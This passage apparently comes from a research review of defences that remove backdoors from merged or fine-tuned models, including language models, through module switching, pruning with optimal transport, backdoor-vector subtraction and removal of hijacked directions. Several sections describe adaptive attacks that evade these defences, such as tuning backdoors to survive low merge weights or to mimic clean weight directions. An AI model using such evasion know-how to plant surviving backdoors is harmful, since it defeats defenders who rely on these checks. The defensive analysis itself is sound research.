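Another baseline, based on MaxFusion, runs both source models and combines their predictions at every step. When both CIFAR-10 models had backdoors, the hat trigger worked on 93% to 100% of images, even for the three attacks that averaging had almost or completely stopped. This fits the dilution explanation of why averaging works, because MaxFusion leaves both models' weights intact.

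### Does it matter which blocks shrink?

The researchers took DSM apart on one of their tuning cases, the merge of two BadMerging models on CIFAR-10:

| Version | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 100% | 435.4 |
| Full DSM | 0% | 57.1 |
| Reference model alone | 0% | 52.4 |
| Same shrinkage for every block | 0% | 51.7 |
| Randomly chosen blocks, three draws | 0% | 56.0–94.6 |
| Without the consistency measure | 0% | 49.7 |
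| Without the adjustment for usefulness | 0% | 48.5 |
| Without the minimum score for whole models | 97.9% | 406.7 |
| Coefficients rescaled to add up to 1 | 100% | 438.3 |
| Noise and patch tests only | 0% | 51.6 |
| Mask and texture tests only | 100% | 268.0 |
| 4 clean images instead of 8 | 0% | 47.9 |
| 16 clean images instead of 8 | 100% | 130.9 |

In this case, the scoring did not visibly help. Shrinking every block equally removed the backdoor just as well and gave slightly better images. Choosing blocks by their scores alone, without the minimum for whole models, left the backdoor almost untouched. Removal depended on how much of the source models' weight went back to the reference. ASR was still 100% at half strength, but fell to 0.7% at three-quarters strength and to zero at full strength.

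The failure with 16 clean images is worrying, since more data should make a method more reliable. The FID of 130.9 lies between the scores for half and three-quarters strength, so the quality check may have led to a weaker setting, but the paper does not explain the result. Defenders cannot measure ASR, so they would not notice such a failure.

The reference alone had a better FID than DSM, which raises the question of why anyone would merge the other models. The researchers reply that using only the reference discards everything the sources have learned, so it does not count as a merge that preserves their abilities. That is fair in principle, but their experiments do not measure any ability that the sources had and the reference lacked. On CIFAR-10, merging two clean models improved the FID only from 50.92 to 50.36, and applying DSM to that merge gave 51.21. A better test would use sources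 that had learned something new, such as a different style of image, and measure how much of it remained after the shrinkage.

### An attacker who knows the score

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the exact formula for the risk score and trained a BadMerging backdoor to keep its score low. The attacker then contributed the backdoored model to a merge with one clean CIFAR-10 model. ASR after DSM was still zero for all three seeds, and FID rose from 49.58 to 52.47.

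This result is hard to interpret because the paper does not report the ASR of the adapted attack *without* DSM. Training the backdoor to avoid detection may have weakened it so much that ordinary averaging would have stopped it. If the backdoor was still strong and the attacker had achieved a low score, DSM should have shrunk mainly the clean model and left the backdoored one close to its full coefficient, at which the standard version of the attack worked on every image.

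The attacker also targeted DSM's risk score, which seems to matter least because uniform shrinkage worked as well. A more dangerous attacker would try to make the backdoor survive at a small fraction of its original weight. BadMerging already trains for a range of merging coefficients, and an obvious next step would be to extend that range downwards.

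## Building a stand-in when no clean reference model exists

DSM returns weight to a reference model that the defender already trusts. A defender without one can try to make a substitute from the suspect model, from deliberately planted backdoors, or from a few clean examples.

### A pruned copy of the suspect model

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, assume that the defender has only the suspect model. Their method, OTBR, makes a copy without the backdoor, but the copy is much less accurate than the original. OTBR then merges the two to recover the lost accuracy.

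To decide which neurons to remove, the defender feeds the model random noise with random labels and trains it for 20 steps to make its loss as high as possible, the reverse of ordinary training. Each neuron's score, its neuron weight change (NWC), is the total absolute change in its weights:

NWC = Σ |w_after − w_before|

The defender zeroes the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons that change most in this procedure also tend to change most when a model unlearns real poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have. They suggest that when a model unlearns noise, its accuracy eventually collapses but the backdoor keeps working, as happens when it unlearns clean images.

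Averaging the pruned copy with the original is not enough, because the suspicious neurons that the defender set to zero come back at half strength and all the others stay the same. OTBR therefore rebuilds the suspicious neurons before merging, using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move material from one set of places to another.

Here the places are the neurons in a layer. Every neuron in the pruned copy supplies the same amount of material, and every neuron in the original receives an amount proportional to its NWC, so the most suspicious neurons receive the most. The cost of a move is the squared distance between the two neurons' weights. If Tᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from neuron i in the copy to position j in the original, the new weights at position j are a weighted average:

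w_new,j = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ wᵢ / Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ

Suppose OTBR rebuilds a suspicious position from two neurons, taking two thirds from one with a weight of 0.9 and one third from one with a weight of 0.3. The new weight is the weighted average, 0.7. The defender then averages the rebuilt layer with the original one, so if the original weight at that position was 1.9, it becomes 1.3. OTBR works through the layers in order and rearranges each layer's incoming connections to fit the previous layer.

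The table shows what each step contributes on CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy.

| Attack | Pruned copy alone | Plain average with the original | Full OTBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 1.6%, 85.0% | 81.1%, 91.3% | 1.1%, 90.1% |
| Blended (faint overlaid picture) | 4.7%, 69.1% | 16.8%, 92.1% | 1.6%, 92.0% |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 0.8%, 54.2% | 60.4%, 91.0% | 9.7%, 87.7% |
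| SSBA (different pattern in each image) | 0.0%, 40.6% | 40.6%, 89.8% | 9.5%, 85.3% |

Matching the neurons clearly helps. The scores also matter at this stage, because OTBR stopped working reliably when the suspicious neurons received equal or random amounts of mass instead of amounts based on their scores.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of attack and image dataset. They counted a defence as successful if ASR fell below 20% and accuracy fell by less than ten points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 and took about three seconds per model. ANP succeeded in 10, even though it had 5% of the clean training data. OTBR lowered accuracy by three points on average, with losses ranging from less than half a point to nearly eight.

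A defender with no data cannot measure that loss or check that the settings suit the model. Lin and colleagues recommended giving the rebuilt copy a weight of 0.4 to 0.8, but they could measure both accuracy and ASR. Even a little clean data might make a difference. *TARE* varied only the amount of clean data, keeping the model, the poisoning and the strength of fine-pruning fixed, and the measured drop in accuracy changed by about four points.

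Lin and colleagues used only small image classifiers and did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about OTBR could try to train the backdoor's neurons to change little during unlearning.

### A backdoor made by the defender

Pawlak and colleagues use the name "backdoor vector" for the difference between a poisoned model and its clean counterpart:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Since a defender cannot compute the attacker's vector, IBVS (short for Injection BV Subtraction) subtracts the vector of the defender's own backdoor instead:

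θ_defended = θ_merged − λ · BV_own

The defender can plant that backdoor with any dataset. IBVS can work only if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways, and Pawlak and colleagues think many do because of the kind of trigger involved.

Backdoor triggers can be injected or inherent. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that has no effect until someone trains a model to respond to it. Inherent triggers, which BadMerging uses, exploit weaknesses already in the base model.

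When they merged only clean models, injected triggers had no effect, but inherent ones still worked. Inherent triggers weakened as more models joined the merge if the models had all learned the same task, but stayed effective if the models had learned different tasks. An attacker can therefore fool some merged models without contributing anything to them. This also limits how much a clean reference model can help, since a model fine-tuned from the same base on clean data may have the same weakness.

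Attacks on the same weakness produce similar weight changes. On the ImageNet-100 photograph dataset, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 between BadMerging's backdoor vectors, 0.54 between ordinary task vectors and 0.47 between vectors for an injected trigger. Adding the vector for an injected trigger also made BadMerging more effective, although the reverse was not true. This effect is the main reason to expect that subtracting such a vector would help defend against BadMerging.

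Pawlak and colleagues tested IBVS on merges of one attacked CLIP model with nine clean models for the same task. They also strengthened BadMerging by adding up several of its backdoor vectors and keeping only the parameters that all of them moved in the same direction. The table gives ASR before and after IBVS.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 27.3%, 11.1% | 84.0%, 50.7% |
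| Two vectors combined | 55.1%, 26.2% | 98.2%, 84.5% |
| Three vectors combined | 79.7%, 47.1% | 99.7%, 96.4% |

Accuracy fell by less than one point, but a defence that leaves an ASR of 51% or 96% has not made the model safe. Pawlak and colleagues describe IBVS as a simple baseline, which fits its poor results in Zhu and colleagues' tests. They also call it "assumption-free" in their abstract, but it assumes that the defender's backdoor resembles the attacker's.

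The combined attack also weakens the case for plain averaging. In merges of six models for the same task, the injected BadNets trigger worked on less than 1% of images, as expected if averaging dilutes the backdoor. When the attacker combined several vectors, the trigger worked on every image and accuracy fell by less than one point. Adding the vectors instead of averaging them makes the remaining changes larger, which probably helps them survive the merge.

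### A pool of simulated attacks

In *Plato's Form*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) plant many backdoors instead of one. Largely the same team developed conflict models and *Lethe*. Their new method, ProtoPurify, is meant for a service that repairs language models for customers and knows the base model but not the trigger, the attacker's goal or the customer's data.

The service does most of its computation in advance. For each combination of public dataset and known attack, it trains a clean model and a backdoored one, then subtracts one from the other to get a backdoor vector. It averages the vectors for each dataset into a prototype, using 50 vectors per prototype in the experiments.

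When a suspect model arrives, the service does the following:

1. Subtract the base model and choose the prototype with the highest cosine similarity to the difference.
2. Compare the two layer by layer. The similarity is usually low and stable in the early layers, then rises sharply. Leave the layers before the rise alone, because they handle basic features of language.
3. In each remaining weight matrix, use singular value decomposition to split the change from the base, ΔW, into simple components: ΔW = Σ λᵢ aᵢbᵢᵀ. Here λᵢ is the size of a component, and aᵢbᵢᵀ is its direction.
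4. Score each component by how strongly the prototype P points in the same direction: cᵢ = |⟨P, aᵢbᵢᵀ⟩|.
5. If a component's score is at least η standard deviations above the average for its matrix, multiply its size by 1 − α. The researchers recommend an α between 0.9 and 1.

For example, suppose a matrix has three components with sizes 3, 2 and 1 and scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. With η = 1, the threshold is about 0.74, so only the second component exceeds it. With α = 0.9, that component's size falls from 2 to 0.2. The largest component is unchanged, so this rule avoids the weakness of selecting by size alone.

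Subtracting the clean twin was essential. When Chen and colleagues instead built the prototypes from the backdoored models' full task vectors, ASR on SST-2 stayed between 46% and 74%. On the emotion task, the repaired models' accuracy fell to between 0% and 24%.

The main tests covered Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with four attacks on five classification datasets. ASR averaged about 12% after ProtoPurify, compared with about 31% after *Lethe*, which had done far better in its own paper's tests on a different model. The abstract's claim that ProtoPurify reduces ASR to below 10% is true of only 16 of the 40 classification tests, and the highest ASR was 33.1%. The claim that accuracy falls by less than three points also has exceptions, including an emotion test in which it fell from 94.9% to 86.1%.

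For each of these tests, the researchers removed the prototype made from the same dataset but left the attacks they were testing in the pool. They ran two separate experiments on how much a good match matters. One compared ten vectors that used the right type of trigger with ten chosen at random, and the other compared pools with and without vectors from related tasks.

| Test | ASR with matching vectors | ASR with random vectors or no related task |
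|---|---|---|
| Attack: CBA, emotion | 6.7% | 37.2% |
| Attack: CBA, SST-2 | 5.3% | 23.8% |
| Attack: BadEdit, emotion | 11.6% | 24.7% |
| Attack: BadEdit, SST-2 | 8.2% | 31.9% |
| Task: emotion | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Task: SST-2 | 13.1% | 16.5% |

Accuracy was also three to nine points lower without a match. Knowing the type of attack seems to matter more than knowing the task. The random vectors may have included some of the right type, so a pool with none of that type could do even worse.

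The results for chat models are more encouraging. Using prototypes made only from classification tasks, ProtoPurify reduced the ASR of three chat attacks to between 6% and 9%. Two of them, DTBA and AutoPoison, were probably not in the pool. Some backdoors therefore seem to share enough structure for the method to work on unfamiliar attacks, though the random-vector results show that the service cannot rely on this.

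Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who amplifies the components that ProtoPurify is likely to shrink. Average ASR after the defence was still between 8% and 11%, even when the attacker had the exact prototype. But amplifying a component does not hide it, so a more serious test would be an attacker who uses the prototype to train a backdoor that points in a different direction.

### Eight steps of clean training

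Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, estimate what clean training looks like rather than modelling backdoors. (This is not the Yang who developed DAM.) Vision-language models describe images and answer questions about them. Developers often adapt one by fine-tuning only its adapter, a small network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model. The researchers put the backdoor in the adapter in most of their experiments.

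In OrthoPurify, the defender has the adapter's original public weights and 64 clean examples, and fine-tunes the weights on those examples for eight steps. The resulting "pseudo-benign" model is far from fully trained, but the defender uses it only to learn the directions in which clean training would move the weights.

For each weight matrix, the defender then:

1. Computes the suspect model's change from the original weights, ΔW, and finds the ten directions in which it is largest.
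2. Finds the same number of directions for the pseudo-benign model.
3. Measures the principal angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both models changed along that direction, and an angle near 90° means that only the suspect did.
4. Collects the suspect's directions with angles above 50° into a matrix D and removes them:

W_purified = W_suspect − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The choice of 50° comes from comparisons with a properly trained clean model. For all six attacks, most angles were below 30°, but one was above 70°. Yang and colleagues call the outlying directions "hijacked" because the backdoor seems to take them over from the normal task. Two steps of clean training were enough to find almost the same directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They argue that further training mainly makes the changes larger without altering their directions much.

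Removing the hijacked directions reduced ASR to zero for every attack on the captioning model, while removing the same number of random directions left an average ASR between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. This is much better evidence for the selection than there is for DSM's choice of blocks. Keeping only the hijacked directions produced a weak backdoor, so the attack also relies on changes that it shares with the normal task.

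The table compares OrthoPurify with ordinary fine-tuning of the suspect adapter on 1,000 clean examples. Each entry gives ASR, then quality on clean images, both averaged over six attacks. For captions, quality is CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions. For questions, it is an accuracy score out of 100.

| Model and task | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
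| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 96.0%, 120.8 | 82.6%, 132.2 | 0%, 126.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions | 97.5%, 72.2 | 95.6%, 67.4 | 0%, 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | 99.1%, 62.8 | 51.2%, 63.4 | 0%, 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions | 99.0%, 84.1 | 16.9%, 48.5 | 0%, 83.5 |

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 24 cases, each tested on 512 images. Clean fine-tuning sometimes stopped the attack on Qwen3-VL but often ruined the model's answers, in one case lowering its score from 83.6 to 8.7. LLaVA wrote better captions after fine-tuning than after OrthoPurify, but most of the backdoors still worked. In a timed test, OrthoPurify took 46 seconds and fine-tuning took about 25 minutes.

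OrthoPurify also worked against backdoors that were not confined to an adapter. Yang and colleagues planted two by fine-tuning all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA, and the method reduced the attack success rate of both to zero.

It is less clear whether the suspect adapter was worth saving, since the attackers had trained it on only 3,000 examples. A defender with the 1,000 clean examples used for ordinary fine-tuning could train the public adapter on them instead, though the paper does not report how well that would work. Repairing the suspect adapter makes more sense when the defender has only 64 examples.

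The examples don't have to match the task closely. When the defender used different photographs, much shorter captions or a question-answering dataset, ASR was still zero for both attacks tested. Quality suffered more: against BadNets, the repaired model's CIDEr was 125.9 with matching examples and 111.8 with photographs from another collection. Repairing a model that had no backdoor was mostly harmless, though LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

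An adaptive attacker can defeat OrthoPurify's default settings. Yang and colleagues penalised the attacker's model for changing in directions that clean training would not use, which brought the angles below 50°. For a wide range of penalties, ASR after OrthoPurify was between 91% and 96%. Lowering the threshold to 30° reduced ASR to 25% or less, and lowering it to 20° reduced ASR to zero with little loss of quality. Penalties above that range destroyed the backdoor without any defence.

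The researchers conclude that the attacker cannot escape the defence, because the defender can lower the threshold. But a defender who does not know that the attacker has adapted, and cannot measure ASR, has no obvious reason to lower it. Starting at 20° would be safer, although the adaptive tests covered only BadNets on one model.

### How much trust is left

| Method | What the defender makes | What the defender still relies on |
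|---|---|---|
| OTBR | A pruned copy of the suspect model | Noise exposing the backdoor's neurons, and settings that suit the model |
| IBVS | One backdoor vector | The base model, data for training two models, and a resemblance between the two backdoors |
| ProtoPurify | A pool of backdoor vectors | The base model, and a pool that resembles the attack |
| OrthoPurify | A briefly trained clean model | The base model, clean examples, and a low enough angle threshold |

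OTBR requires the least trust in outside resources, but it gives the defender no way to check the result. IBVS and ProtoPurify rely on a guess about the attacker instead of a trusted model. ProtoPurify's guess is much better informed, though its results still depend heavily on which attacks the service has simulated.

OrthoPurify offers the most attractive trade-off because a defender can inspect 64 examples by hand, which is impossible with the billions of parameters in a reference model, and does not have to anticipate the type of attack. Its weakest assumption is that a backdoor must change the weights in directions that clean training would not. The adaptive attack shows that this is only partly true, because the backdoor still worked almost every time when its directions were much closer to the clean ones.

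ProtoPurify and OrthoPurify, like Fine-mixing, cannot remove a backdoor that was already in the base model. OTBR does not use the base model, so in principle it could remove such a backdoor, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

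## Recombining compromised models without a clean one

OTBR, IBVS, ProtoPurify and OrthoPurify each repair a single suspect model. A defender may instead have several models for the same task without knowing which are clean. The Module-Switching Defense (MSD), which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, can combine such models even if they all have backdoors. It builds a new model by taking some weight matrices from one model and the rest from another.

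Li and colleagues begin their case for MSD by noting that people who download models from public sites seldom have the original training data, a curated dataset or a proxy model they can trust. Tong and colleagues' GMS takes replacement modules from a single proxy, which could introduce its own backdoor. Yang and colleagues' DAM doesn't require the defender to know which models have backdoors, but it resets parameters to a base model that must be clean. Plain averaging requires no trusted model. However, Li and colleagues say that averaging and DAM typically need three to six models to work well, and they designed MSD to work with two.

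### Averaging with only a few models

Averaging two models leaves half of each backdoor change in place, which is often enough for the trigger to work. Arora and colleagues measured ASRs of 35% to 66% with one clean partner trained on the same film reviews (SST-2). Most results were worse when the clean partner was trained on IMDB, Yelp or Amazon reviews instead. The ranges in the table cover the different choices of partner.

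| Clean partners from other datasets | ASR, rare word (BadNets) | ASR, inserted sentence (InsertSent) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 78.0–99.5% | 23.9–99.4% |
| Two | 22.3–53.8% | 6.2–30.5% |
| Three | 13.1% | 5.1% |

The IMDB model failed as the only partner, with an ASR of 99.5% for the rare word, but adding it to the Yelp and Amazon models lowered ASR from 22.3% to 13.1%.

### What switching does in a two-layer network

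Li and colleagues explain MSD with a simple network that multiplies its input x by W₁ and then by W₂. Fine-tuning on poisoned data adds ΔW₁ and ΔW₂:

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁)x = (S + B)x

S = W₂W₁ is what the pre-trained network computed, and B is the backdoor term:

B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The last product is small because it multiplies two small changes. In the RoBERTa-large models they checked, it averaged less than 4% of the size of the rest of B, so they drop it.

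The calculation is easy to follow with single numbers in place of matrices. Suppose both layers have a pre-trained weight of 1. Model M changes them by 0.4 and 0.2, and model N changes them by −0.1 and 0.3. Each backdoor term is the sum of the two changes. The last column gives the sum of the distances from each combined model's output to M's and N's outputs, for an input of 1.

| Model | Change to layer 1 | Change to layer 2 | Backdoor term | Distance from M plus distance from N |
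|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – |
| N | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Layer 1 from M, layer 2 from N | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Layer 1 from N, layer 2 from M | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |

Li and colleagues prove that the average's total distance is never greater than the mean of the two switched models' totals. The average's backdoor term is the mean of the switched models' terms, so the gap between the average's output and M's is the mean of the switched models' gaps from M. By the triangle inequality, the length of this mean gap is at most the mean of the two gaps' lengths. The same is true of the gaps from N, and adding the two inequalities gives the theorem. In this example, the average's total is 0.4 and the mean of the switched models' totals is 0.6.

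Being further from two backdoored models does not necessarily mean having a weaker backdoor. One of the switched models has a backdoor term of 0.7, higher than either original, yet its total distance is the same as that of the model with a term of 0.1. The two totals are always equal, because each is the effect of swapping layer 1 plus the effect of swapping layer 2. The theorem therefore cannot show a defender which switched model to use. Switching doesn't weaken the backdoor on average either, since the mean of 0.7 and 0.1 is 0.4, the same as for averaging. The gain depends entirely on choosing the right candidate. (With the dropped product included, the two terms would be 0.82 and 0.08, so the choice would matter even more.)

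The theorem concerns distances between the outputs of a linear network and does not predict ASR. It also treats everything that fine-tuning changed as part of the backdoor, although a real classifier also learns its task during fine-tuning. The useful changes probably survive switching, as they survive averaging, because all the source models have learned the same task.

### Searching for a pattern of modules

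The defender has to choose a source model for each of the 144 modules in RoBERTa-large. Li and colleagues think of a backdoor as a shortcut that runs through connected modules, and they try to break it by taking neighbouring modules from different models. They score each pattern of choices, which they call a strategy, by five rules:

- **Within a layer.** The strategy loses a point for each pair of adjacent modules from the same model, such as a query matrix and a key matrix.
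- **Between consecutive layers.** It loses a point for each directly connected pair from the same model, such as the last feed-forward matrix of one layer and the query matrix of the next.
- **Across residual connections.** Each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can read, known as the residual stream. A pair from the same model that is connected this way costs 0.5 points if the modules are one layer apart, 0.25 if they are two layers apart, and so on.
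- **Balance.** The strategy loses points if one model supplies more than its share of any type of module.
- **Variety.** It gains a point for each different arrangement of modules within a layer.

The search starts with random strategies. It repeatedly selects a good one, makes a random change and keeps the strategies with the highest scores. After 2 million generations, which took 2.6 hours on a desktop processor, the best strategy for two models scored −75.0. It still had 48 adjacent pairs from the same model within layers and 15 between consecutive layers. With only two source models, the search can reduce the number of such pairs but evidently cannot remove them all.

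The score depends only on the architecture, so the search uses no weights or data from the models. A defender can reuse one strategy for any task. Li and colleagues also applied the RoBERTa-large strategy to BERT-large and DeBERTa-large without searching again. Merging with an existing strategy takes 16 seconds. However, the strategy contains no information about where a particular backdoor is.

A higher score does not guarantee a safer model. When Li and colleagues stopped a search early, the strategy it produced scored −94.2 and left an ASR of 39.4% in a merge of a clean model with a BadNets one, compared with 12.2% for the full search. They conclude that the score predicts how well a strategy will work. However, two more full searches produced strategies that scored −76.5 and −72.0, close to the main strategy's −75.0. In a merge of BadNets and InsertSent models, they left average ASRs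 of 23.5% and 30.0%, compared with 22.0% for the main strategy. If the paper lists the scores and ASRs in the same order, the strategy with the best score left the highest ASR.

The rule about consecutive layers seems to matter most. Removing it raised ASR by 10 to 25 points in three test merges. Removing the rule about pairs within a layer raised ASR in two of them but lowered it by 10.7 points in the third. Li and colleagues did not compare their strategies with a random assignment of modules, which would have shown how much the rules contribute as a whole.

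### Choosing between the candidates

With two models, a strategy produces two candidates, because either model can take either role. The defender chooses between them as follows:

1. For each source model and for their plain average, start with a random input and adjust it until the model predicts a given class. Record the features in the model's final layer, and repeat for every class.
2. Measure how far these artificial features are from those of clean examples of other classes. Treat the class with the greatest total distance as the attacker's likely target.
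3. Use the averaged model's artificial features for that class as a stand-in for the backdoor.
4. Run clean examples of other classes through both candidates, and keep the candidate whose features are further from the stand-in.

This takes less than a minute, but it requires 20 to 50 clean examples per class, so MSD still needs trusted data even though it doesn't need a trusted model. For SST-2, which has two classes, that is 40 to 100 examples, about as many as the 64 that Fine-mixing mostly used. For a dataset with 200 classes, it is 4,000 to 10,000.

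The table gives results on SST-2 for RoBERTa-large with 20% of the training data poisoned. Each figure is the ASR averaged over the triggers in the merge. Li and colleagues reported results for the rejected candidate only when both source models had backdoors.

| Models merged | Averaging | MSD | Rejected candidate | A clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, InsertSent | 31.9% | 22.0% | 31.2% | 3.2% |
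| BadNets, LWS | 62.2% | 40.4% | 72.4% | 8.5% |
| BadNets, HiddenKiller | 46.4% | 34.1% | 48.5% | 10.3% |
| InsertSent, LWS | 29.2% | 25.8% | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| InsertSent, HiddenKiller | 20.5% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| LWS, HiddenKiller | 51.1% | 52.9% | 49.6% | 14.7% |
| Clean, BadNets | 39.3% | 12.2% | – | 4.1% |
| Clean, InsertSent | 5.5% | 4.1% | – | 2.2% |
| Clean, LWS | 43.3% | 39.0% | – | 12.8% |
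| Clean, HiddenKiller | 24.9% | 25.5% | – | 16.5% |

These results fit the two-layer example well. Over the six merges of two backdoored models, ASR averaged 40.2% with plain averaging and 37.2% across both MSD candidates. Choosing a candidate at random would therefore lower ASR by only three points on average. The selection step lowered the average to 32.4%. It chose the better candidate in four of the six merges, and in the other two its choice had only a slightly higher ASR than the alternative. The choice mattered most for BadNets with LWS, where the rejected candidate was worse than plain averaging.

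### How much better than averaging?

Across all ten SST-2 merges, MSD reduced the average ASR from 35.4% to 27.5%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the four merges that included a BadNets model. In the other six, the average fell only from 29.1% to 27.8%. Accuracy stayed at about 96% with both methods.

MSD also had a modest advantage on two other text tasks. Average ASR over ten merges fell from 49.2% to 44.8% on MNLI and from 47.6% to 38.7% on AG News. MSD did better than averaging in 24 of the 30 text merges, but ASR usually stayed far above a clean model's. On AG News, a clean model gave the attacker's label to only 1% of triggered inputs.

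DARE, another merging method, randomly drops part of each task vector and enlarges the rest. It did better than MSD on AG News when one of the models was clean, leaving ASRs between 2.6% and 33.6% in those four merges, compared with 15.7% to 48.0% for MSD. But DARE was unreliable when both models had backdoors. In a merge of InsertSent and LWS models, it reduced the LWS trigger's ASR to 1.2% but left the InsertSent trigger's at 99.6%. MSD reduced them to 16.7% and 9.5% respectively.

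The improvement over averaging was also smaller when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. With 1% poisoned instead of 20%, MSD was two or three points better than averaging in two merges and eight points worse in another, although Li and colleagues say it was consistently better.

Adding a third model reduced the ASR more than using MSD did, even though the third model also had a backdoor. Averaging the BadNets and LWS models left an ASR of 62.2%, while MSD with the same two models left 40.4%. Averaging them with an InsertSent model left 11.5%, and MSD with the same three models left 13.0%. Over four such three-model merges, the two methods differed by less than a percentage point on average. MSD is therefore most useful to a defender who can find only two suitable models.

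That defender might also consider Fine-mixing, which needs only one suspect model if the pre-trained weights are clean. Its average ASR on SST-2 was 16.6%, but that test used BERT and different attacks, and Li and colleagues did not include Fine-mixing in their comparison.

Averaging came close to a clean model's ASR in many of the image tests, so MSD had less to improve. On CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, a clean model had an ASR of about 10% for most triggers. The largest gain was in a merge of BadNets with PhysicalBA, an attack meant for triggers in the physical world. The ASR was 18.5% after MSD and 39.5% after averaging. On TinyImageNet, the same pair of attacks still had an ASR of 38.7% after MSD, compared with 47.2% after averaging, and MSD's accuracy was almost four points lower. With ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the ASRs of the two methods differed by less than one point, and averaging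 was slightly more accurate.

### Models that share a backdoor

If two of four models share a backdoor, plain averaging keeps about half of the backdoor change, the same as when one of two models is backdoored. An attacker could arrange this by uploading several models with the same backdoor under different names.

Li and colleagues tested it with four SST-2 models in two pairs, each pair with its own backdoor:

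| Pairs of models | Averaging | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, InsertSent | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| BadNets, LWS | 62.2% | 55.7% |
| BadNets, HiddenKiller | 46.4% | 33.3% |

The averaging results are the same, to the decimal, as with one model of each kind. Each pair may have been two copies of one model, since duplicating both models leaves their average unchanged. Two separately trained models with the same trigger would be a more realistic test. MSD still did better than averaging in all three cases, but adding the second models weakened it with BadNets and LWS, where it left an ASR of 55.7%, up from 40.4% with one of each.

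The BadNets and PhysicalBA merge on CIFAR-10 may have been an unplanned case of shared backdoors. The two triggers had almost identical ASRs under every merging method, including 39.5% for both after averaging and 72.2% for both after DARE. The model probably processed both triggers in much the same way, which would explain why averaging did so much worse on this pair than on most others.

Li and colleagues also merged two BadNets models that used the same kind of trigger with opposite target labels. MSD reduced the average ASR from 40.2% to 27.4%. Li and colleagues did not report a test in which every model had the same trigger and target. Recombining modules seems unlikely to help much in that case, because every replacement would come from a model with the same backdoor.

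Training on clean data can still help in that situation. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, started with two image classifiers that they had trained on the same poisoned data. They connected the two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

The defender trains θ, a third set of weights, so that models all along the curve classify clean images correctly. At t = 0.1, the new model is 81% w₁, 18% θ and 1% w₂. A defender with only one suspect model can fine-tune a copy of it and use the copy as the other end of the curve.

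On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 clean images, this model had an ASR of 1.1% and was about as accurate as the originals, at 88%. With 50 images, ASR was 2.5% but accuracy was only 63%. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the CIFAR-10 backdoor equally well but lost more accuracy. The curve had a clearer advantage on SVHN's house numbers. With 250 clean images, both methods gave 89% accuracy, but ASR was 4.3% on the curve and 63% after fine-tuning. Unlike MSD's selection step, this approach uses the clean data to change the weights, so it does not depend on the two models having different backdoors.

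### Do backdoors sit in separate modules?

MSD assumes that a backdoor depends on specific modules and that different models seldom have their backdoors in the same place. Some evidence from larger models supports this. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025; not the Lin behind OTBR) disabled individual attention heads in a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters. Disabling a single head in the most important layers reduced ASR by 38% to 60%. Which layers mattered most depended on the backdoor. The original backdoor relied mainly on layer 18, but after the researchers trained new backdoors into the same model, the critical layer was layer 4.

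Other evidence suggests that backdoors are harder to isolate. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied language models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. Earlier work on the same models had found that the trigger uses the components that normally handle language, rather than a separate hidden circuit. Antoun and colleagues broke the models' internal signals into simpler features and tested each one. Features in the attention and feed-forward modules often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the language switch. Features in the residual stream gave much better control over the switch.

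MSD can replace attention and feed-forward modules but not the residual stream, which has no weights of its own. Switching could still work by replacing the modules that write the trigger's signal into the stream. But if the backdoor relies on components inherited from a shared base model, the replacement modules may support it almost as well as the originals.

Li and colleagues compared the strategies from three searches and found that all three used the same source model for only 10 of the 144 modules, or 6.94%. They conclude that MSD disrupts the network broadly, without relying on a few critical modules. Their conclusion seems right, since quite different strategies all worked to some extent. It also means that a backdoor's location matters less to MSD than their original explanation implies.

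The strategies are more alike than the figure of 6.94% suggests, because the choice of which model to label first is arbitrary and the selection step tests both versions anyway. In each of the other 134 positions, two strategies agree and one differs. Swapping the labels in the strategy that differs most often would make all three agree on at least 45 positions, or 31%, compared with about 25% for three random strategies.

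### An attacker who knows the strategy

If a strategy is public, attackers can see which modules of their model will end up in the merge. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who had seen their main strategy and continued training only those modules on poisoned data. They merged this BadNets model with an InsertSent one, using the strategies from the other two searches. Average ASR was 14.3% with one and 31.5% with the other, compared with 34.5% for plain averaging. With the less effective strategy, the BadNets trigger still worked on 57.5% of inputs.

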